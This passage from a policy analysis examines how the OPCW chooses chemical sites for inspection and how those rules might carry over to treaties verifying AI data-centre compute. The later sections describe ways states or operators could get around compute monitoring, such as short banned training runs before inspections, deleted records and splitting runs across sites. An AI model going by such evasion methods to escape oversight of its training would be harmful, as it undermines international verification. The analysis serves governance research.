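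The 2022 plan met the minimum by only two countries, so losing three of the 42 would have put it below half. If the Secretariat had randomly cut the list from 162 sites to 110, a country with only one selected site would have had about a one-in-three chance of losing it. If nine or ten such countries had no other industry inspection planned, the plan would have lost three of them on average. The 53 per cent is therefore a fair result for the method, but a programme of 110 sites may well have missed the guideline.

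OPCW counted 39 host countries in 2025, one short of the minimum if 80 countries still had inspectable facilities. The shortfall is small given that there were 41 fewer inspections than before the pandemic, but the plans for 2021 and 2022 had already been moving toward a shortfall.

The Secretariat also compares the results with a less demanding standard, the forecast it made when it adopted the present method, which was that inspections would reach 32 countries a year. OPCW reports that the number has stayed above this. It credits the division into pools, the larger share of repeat visits and the annual ceiling, which moves inspections from large producers to other countries. But 32 out of 79 countries is only 41 per cent, so the Secretariat could exceed its forecast and still fall well short of the Council's guideline.

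Meeting the 50 per cent minimum would not guarantee the Council's other aim, that no country should go more than about eight years between inspections. If the 19 countries with at least four uninspected sites in pool A all hosted inspections every year, the other 60 would share the remaining 21 places, and each would have a 35 per cent chance of an inspection in a given year. They would wait about three years on average, but one or two of them could still expect to go eight years without an inspection.

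Spreading inspections widely also costs more. To save money, the Secretariat tries to arrange sequential inspections, in which a team inspects more than one site on the same trip. OPCW recorded 54 such missions in 2024, 42 of them within one country. The Secretariat can't save money this way in a country with only one selected site unless inspectors combine the visit with one in another country. As travel costs rise, the Secretariat has a financial reason to prefer the countries that already receive the most inspections, although the draw limits how far it can do so.

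### Shares by region

The OPCW sorts its members into five regional groups. The next table compares each group's share of inspectable OCPFs with its share of the sites in the plans for 2021 and 2022. Each group's share of inspectable sites was the same for both plans.

| Regional group | Inspectable sites | 2021 plan | 2022 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 47% | 51% |
| Western Europe and Others | 31% | 35% | 32% |
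| Eastern Europe | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Asia and the Western group, which includes the United States, had 90 per cent of the sites and 83 per cent of the planned inspections in 2022. The gap is entirely due to Asia, whose share of inspections was smaller than its share of sites. Eastern Europe's share of inspections was twice its share of sites, so an average site there was more than twice as likely to be selected as an average site in Asia. The percentages for the smaller groups are rough, because 8 per cent of 162 inspections is only 13, and one or two more would change the share noticeably.

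The method has no rule for balancing regions. The regional differences are a by-product of weighting by country, which favours sites in countries that have few of them, and of the ceiling on the largest producers. The ceiling had some effect in both years, since the Secretariat moved inspections out of countries that had reached it. The OPCW does not publish regional shares from before those transfers, so it is impossible to tell how much of Asia's shortfall is due to the ceiling rather than the formula.

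If fairness means that every site has an equal chance of selection, these results are unfair to Eastern Europe and Latin America. A government that prefers equal chances for countries could object that two regional groups still receive more than four-fifths of the inspections. The draw does not send inspectors mainly to poorer regions with small chemical industries. Africa, for example, was due to receive about two of the 162 inspections.

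Countries with similar numbers of sites can receive quite different numbers of inspections in a year. Those with between 105 and 160 sites were due to receive between two and nine inspections in 2022, and between five and ten in 2021. OPCW describes such numbers as comparable. Nine inspections are a much heavier load than two for a government that has to prepare companies and escort inspectors, but the difference does not necessarily mean that the method treats countries inconsistently. If each of these countries could expect six inspections on average, chance alone would give a country between two and nine about nine times out of ten. Differences in relevance and in the number of uninspected sites would widen the range further.

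### The shrinking stock of uninspected sites

For the 2022 selection, more than half of the 79 countries had no sites in pool A, and three-quarters had three or fewer. Another 15 had between 4 and 43, and four had between 50 and 350. The numbers for pools B and C were similar, as expected, since the Secretariat divides each country's uninspected sites into thirds.

The OPCW expects the 15 countries in the middle to have few or no uninspected sites within "the coming few years". After that, four or five countries will probably have nearly all the uninspected sites. The OPCW does not name these countries.

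The annual ceiling then becomes a serious obstacle, because each of the four or five countries can receive at most 20 OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections a year. A country with 350 sites in each of the three pools has 1,050 that inspectors have never visited. At 20 a year, visiting them all would take more than 50 years, even with no repeat visits, Schedule 3 inspections or new plants. The number of unvisited sites in the largest country may be growing. The upper end of the range for each pool rose from 330 sites in the 2021 selection to 350 in the next one, while the pandemic had stopped most inspections.

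The ceiling will also leave the Secretariat with inspections it can't use for uninspected sites. Under the percentages in use since 2014, 80 per cent of OCPF inspections go to these sites. The table shows how many of those inspections would be left over once only four or five countries still had uninspected sites and each hosted 20 inspections.

| | 130 OCPF inspections, as in 2025 | 162, as in the analysis for 2022 |
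|---|---|---|
| Set aside for uninspected sites | 104 | 130 |
| Left over with four such countries | 24 | 50 |
| Left over with five such countries | 4 | 30 |

These are minimum figures, because Schedule 3 inspections and repeat visits in the same countries also count towards the 20.

The simplest response would be to give repeat visits a larger share, which the Director-General can do in the yearly review of the percentages. With four countries at their ceilings, at least 82 of 162 inspections would have to be elsewhere, and nearly all of those would be repeat visits. However, the number of sites planned for repeat inspections fell from 34 in 2020 to 27 in 2021 and 16 in 2022, and the OPCW does not explain the decline.

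More repeat visits would help to meet the guideline on the number of countries, because most small producing countries now have sites only in the pool for repeat visits. They would also let inspectors check whether plants had changed since the last visit. But the Council's guidelines give priority to uninspected sites, and half the programme would go to sites already inspected. A solvent plant in a small country could be inspected a fourth time before hundreds of more adaptable plants in the largest country had been inspected at all.

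A higher ceiling would address the problem more directly. If each of the four countries could host 30 inspections a year, together they could host 120, nearly all of the 130 set aside for uninspected sites in the larger programme. The country with 1,050 uninspected sites would still need 35 years to have them all inspected. But the treaty sets the ceiling, so the Secretariat cannot raise it alone, and the governments that would host the extra inspections have an obvious reason to resist.

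The Secretariat has known about the shrinking stock of uninspected sites since at least 4 October 2021, when it discussed the subject with governments in the Industry Cluster. It also prepared a paper on the number of countries that still had such sites and placed it on a website for member states. The public reports of 2022 and 2023 both describe the decline, but neither recommends a remedy.

### The inspections budgeted for 2026 and 2027

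OCPFs received seven fewer inspections in 2025 than the year before, while Schedule 2 sites received seven more.

The November 2025 budget decision sets 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 but gives no separate figure for OCPFs (OPCW, 2025). If OCPFs keep their 2024 and 2025 share, they will receive about 137 to 144 inspections in 2026 and 157 to 165 in 2027. The 2027 range is still slightly below the 169 budgeted before the pandemic.

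The figures the Director-General gave the Executive Council on 10 March 2026 imply that inspectors had completed 45 industry inspections since the beginning of January, or 21 per cent of the 2026 plan in 19 per cent of the year. The warning that the full plan might not be feasible was therefore about worsening conditions rather than an existing backlog.

The 2027 funding was preliminary, and the Conference intended to review it during 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on the draft budget for 2027, so the number of inspections may have changed since.

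India has joined the UK government in pressing for the higher number. In its statement to the Conference, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urged the Secretariat to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027. India takes little risk by asking for more, because the ceiling limits it to 20 OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections a year, however large the programme becomes.

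For the same reason, the 31 inspections added between 2026 and 2027 may do little to reduce the number of uninspected sites. Countries already at their ceilings cannot receive any of the additional OCPF inspections, so these would have to go to the middle group of producers until it has no uninspected sites left, and then mostly to sites that inspectors have already visited.

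## Choosing AI data centres for inspection

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models. Researchers have outlined several treaties that would, mostly to stop anyone from training AI systems too powerful to control. Such a treaty would need rules on which sites governments must declare and how inspectors choose among them. It could borrow some of the OPCW's rules for chemical plants, but several would work badly for data centres.

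### What governments would have to declare

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI that is much better than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

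The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips and update the register at least every 90 days, so they would report far more than they tell the OPCW about an OCPF.

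The draft also limits training, the computation that creates or improves a model. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Governments must report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it. The capacity limit fits these thresholds, because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

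*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set numerical limits. The four are the Institute's draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which takes the OPCW as one of its models; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table converts computing speeds into H100-equivalents.

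| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors training runs above | Licenses or monitors computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | 16 H100-equivalents |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 operations | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | About 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | About 1,000 |

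The threshold in the strictest AI ban is a thousand times lower than in the loosest, whereas the debate in chemistry was over whether the 200-tonne threshold should have been 100 or 1,000 tonnes.

The other four proposals concentrate on methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It separates checking that declared computing was what the operator said it was from checking that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. Its six sources of evidence are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

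### How inspectors would pick sites

Few of these plans include anything like the OPCW's draw. The Institute's draft would put every declared site under continuous monitoring, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and, at first, on-site inspectors. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Other researchers would first narrow the list of data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips at each data centre, install cameras, and then exclude facilities that could not support a large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters and protecting trade secrets by having inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks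 for tampering.

Random selection therefore applies to the equipment within a site rather than to the choice of site. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they were training. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, inspectors would then examine the records of a sample of chips. If 1 per cent of a site's chips had taken part in a banned run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance is about the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000, so large sites would not need larger samples. However, nobody has yet developed a secure and efficient way to check such records.

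For undeclared sites, the Institute's draft treaty copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, with a limit of 20 a year in each country. The host country would have to give access within 24 hours. However, every member of the treaty's executive council would have to agree to the inspection. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. No single state can do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

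### Where the large sites are

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest sites in November 2026 as Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment; SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 946 MW; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, with 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

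All three are in the United States, as are most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, even though it includes smaller sites abroad. China's sites appear to be much smaller. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

The public map of AI data centres is too incomplete for a treaty to use in place of declarations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

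### Capacity or last year's use

The OCPF triggers are based on how much a site produced in the previous year, partly because a chemical plant's capacity is hard to establish. A data centre's capacity is easier to establish than its past use. Inspectors can count the chips and look up how fast they run, but to find out what the chips did in the previous year, they need records that the operator could falsify.

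Past use would also be a poor guide to what a data centre could do next. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that had been idle all year could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in less than three hours.

Reporting delays would also matter more for AI data centres. A new chemical plant can operate for about 15 months before it has to appear on the OPCW's list. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, that capacity would more than quadruple in 15 months.

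A capacity trigger would cover many sites that train no advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. But a new tenant could later start a large training run on the same chips. The Convention covers ordinary chemical producers for a similar reason, because their plants could be converted to make weapons. The case is stronger for data centres because their equipment needs less conversion.

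Power would be a less accurate trigger than chips. It would also cover smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A fixed power threshold would also allow more computing each year as chips become more efficient. However, foreign governments can estimate a site's power without entering the building.

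### One large run or the site's total

The Convention applies its 30-tonne trigger to a single PSF chemical in a single plant but adds up all of a site's products for the 200-tonne trigger. The AI proposals mostly resemble the 30-tonne trigger, because they limit each training run separately. Three runs of 9 × 10^23 operations would each be legal under the Institute's draft, even though they total 2.7 times the limit.

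This matters less than it did for the plant that made 29 tonnes each of three PSF chemicals, because three small models do not add up to one large model. However, one run can build on another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways around a limit on runs, including training an existing model further and transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one. The Institute's draft sets a lower limit, 10^23 operations, for further training of existing models. Read literally, the draft would still allow a developer to carry out several such runs in succession, though inspectors would have to approve each one.

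Using a site's total operations as the trigger would create other problems. Running a finished model for customers also takes many operations, so a busy site that trained nothing could have a higher total than one that trained a dangerous model. A developer could split one training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so even fairly small data centres might need monitoring. The Convention's plant site, one location under one operator, is therefore a poor unit for AI inspections. The Institute's draft counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work together over a network.

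The total is more useful as a check. In "compute accounting", the operator keeps a record of everything its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and both sides work out whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a banned run. The method resembles the mass balance that OPCW inspectors draw up at scheduled chemical sites, but it has to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors could explain 95 per cent of them, the remaining 5 per cent would be enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^24, which is over the draft's limit. To rule out a run over the limit across a full year, they would have to account for about 99.7 per cent.

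### Sites that "exclusively" do other work

The Convention exempts sites that made only hydrocarbons or explosives. A similar rule for data centres might exempt those that do only conventional computing, such as hosting websites or storing files.

Meta's Prometheus site shows how quickly such an exemption could become outdated. It opened as a conventional data centre in 2017 but switched to advanced AI work in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The switch was due to raise its power from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. On the OCPF timetable, Prometheus would not have had to appear on a list until the end of March 2026, more than a year after the switch.

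An exemption based on equipment would be safer than one based on purpose. A building without AI chips cannot begin a large training run until somebody installs them, which takes time and leaves purchase records. Inspectors could confirm the absence of chips by looking at the racks, but they would have to take the operator's word for the building's purpose.

A site that uses AI chips only to run existing models for customers is a difficult case because the same chips can usually train new models. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically restricting the chips by connecting them in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the data that chips must exchange during a large training run. Exempting such a site would be reasonable as long as inspectors could confirm that the restriction was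 still in place.

The Institute's draft also allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exceptions depend on what a model is for, which would be harder to check than the speed of a cable. The draft still keeps larger runs for these activities under supervision, which the Convention does not do for its exempt sites.

### Whether the largest site should rank highest

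The OPCW's relevance score is lower for the very largest chemical sites, which are often hard to convert to weapons production. Large AI data centres don't have this limitation, because more chips of the same kind, with equally good connections, can do everything that fewer chips can, and faster. An AI treaty should therefore not give the largest data centres a lower score for their size.

Ranking sites by size alone would still be crude, and the order would depend on how size is measured. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. How a site's chips are connected and used also matters. Suppose one site has 300,000 H100-equivalents locked into small groups that can only run existing models, while another has 30,000 with unrestricted connections and a tenant that develops advanced models. Inspectors should give the second site priority.

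A score for data centres could therefore combine the number of chips, the speed of their connections, the tenants' work and the time since the last inspection. Inspectors could verify the first two directly, which makes them better evidence than the product group codes in the OPCW's score.

Scher and colleagues suggest a looser version of this. They would vary monitoring with a site's likely use for AI and its importance to national security. Former training centres for advanced models might need more monitoring. But the proposal would also give inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated checks there. A secret military data centre might be among the most relevant sites in a country, so this concession could weaken inspections where a violation would do the most harm.

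### What happens to a fixed compute trigger

Some capable models take relatively little computing to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and they describe both as close to the most advanced models of 2025.

Both would have fallen below a trigger at 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The bans at 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are set far too high to have stopped them, but the Institute's limit of 10^24 would have covered both. Public data are scarce, so confident estimates exist for only some models, and a treaty body would need the developers' own records to decide which runs count.

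Chemical triggers go out of date more slowly than computing triggers, because a tonne of a chemical is as useful for weapons now as it was in 1997, while better training methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 10^25, and in about four years using 10^24.

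Lowering the trigger would cover smaller and less visible sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about four months to reach 10^26 operations. It would use about 10 MW, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If the trigger fell to 10^25 operations, a cluster a tenth as large could reach it in the same time. It could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, so it would be difficult to identify from above.

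A treaty would therefore need a quick way to change its limits. Under the Institute's draft, the head of the technical staff could change them immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, after which the executive council would have to approve the change. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. That restriction would slow the decline but be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

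### The OPCW formula applied to twelve states

A hypothetical AI treaty uses the OPCW's selection formula. One state has 100 data centres and another has 36, all with a relevance score of 100. Ten other states have four data centres each, all with a score of 10. All 176 sites are in a single pool.

| | State with 100 sites | State with 36 sites | Ten states with 4 sites each, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
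| Share of all sites | 56.8% | 20.5% | 22.7% |
| Share of all relevance scores | 71.4% | 25.7% | 2.9% |
| Geographical points | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Technical points | 51 | 31 | 41.6 |
| Chance in each draw | 30.6% | 19.2% | 50.2% |
| Chance for each site | 0.31% | 0.53% | 1.25% |

The ten small states would receive about half the draws, although they have only 23 per cent of the sites and the least relevant ones. Each of their sites would be about four times as likely to be drawn as a site in the largest state, even though the latter site scores ten times as high. This is mainly because the formula gives every state one point regardless of how many sites it has, so the ten small states get ten points between them. Sorting the sites into pools as the OPCW does would not correct the imbalance, because it ranks sites only against others in the same country.

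The annual ceiling would make the result more lopsided. It would allow eight inspections in the largest state, four in the state with 36 sites and three in each of the others. Without the ceiling, if 40 inspections were held a year with the same odds in every draw, the largest state could expect about 12, the state with 36 sites about eight and the small states 20 in total. With the ceiling, the numbers would be eight, four and 28. A site in a small state would then have a 70 per cent chance of inspection in a year, and a site in the largest state 8 per cent.

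Some inspections in small states would be justified, because a developer might move a banned project to a country that inspectors rarely visited. But a minimum of one inspection a year in each state would require only ten visits to small states, instead of 28. The remaining 30 could go to the two large states if the treaty also raised or dropped the ceiling.

The large states may well want this themselves. The United States and China would probably join such a treaty mainly to watch each other, and a draw that sent most inspectors elsewhere would do little to reassure them. The Institute's draft lets both run their own verification programmes with full access to the treaty body's information. Their suspicions would therefore influence inspections far more than governments' suspicions do at the OPCW, where members never agreed on how to nominate sites.

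### Where the comparison breaks down

The OPCW needs a draw because thousands of sites are open to inspection and it can visit only a few per cent of them each year. There are far fewer large AI sites. If the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, no more than 202 sites can have 100,000 or more of them. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, so an inspectorate of similar size could visit almost every such site once a year without choosing among them.

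That limit will rise as companies buy more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But companies also build larger sites, and a treaty could limit how many locations they use. The Institute's draft would let the treaty body order a country to move its chips into fewer facilities, whereas no chemical inspectorate could ask companies to move their reactors together. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would go into larger monitored sites, where their owners could still use them remotely.

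Large data centres are also easier to find than secret chemical plants because they need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program used satellite images to identify every data centre above 10 MW in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that a determined government might still hide an undeclared site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

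A yearly OPCW-style visit could establish that a data centre's chips were still there, but it would be weak evidence of how the operator had used them. A chemical company cannot easily remove its reactors and pipework during the five days between notice and inspection, but a data centre operator can switch the same chips between legal and banned work by changing the software. In five days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, 43 times the draft's limit for a training run. The operator could complete a banned run, copy the model elsewhere and delete the records before the inspectors arrived.

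Remote methods could make continuous monitoring cheaper and less intrusive than it would be with resident inspectors. Akash Wasil and colleagues grouped ten verification methods by the access they require in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as established but invasive, and a newer method that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies to trusted computers as not invasive. But inspectors need to know more than where chips are, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around monitoring of chips' activity until researchers make substantial progress on its security. For the near future, assurance will probably be much weaker without people on site.

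Random selection would be most useful for smaller data centres, if a treaty covered them but could not make their owners move the chips. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Many have few or no AI chips, but an inspectorate would need a way to find out which ones. If it made 200 visits a year and gave every site an equal chance of selection, the average time between inspections of a given site would be between 50 and 150 years, compared with 32 years for an OCPF.
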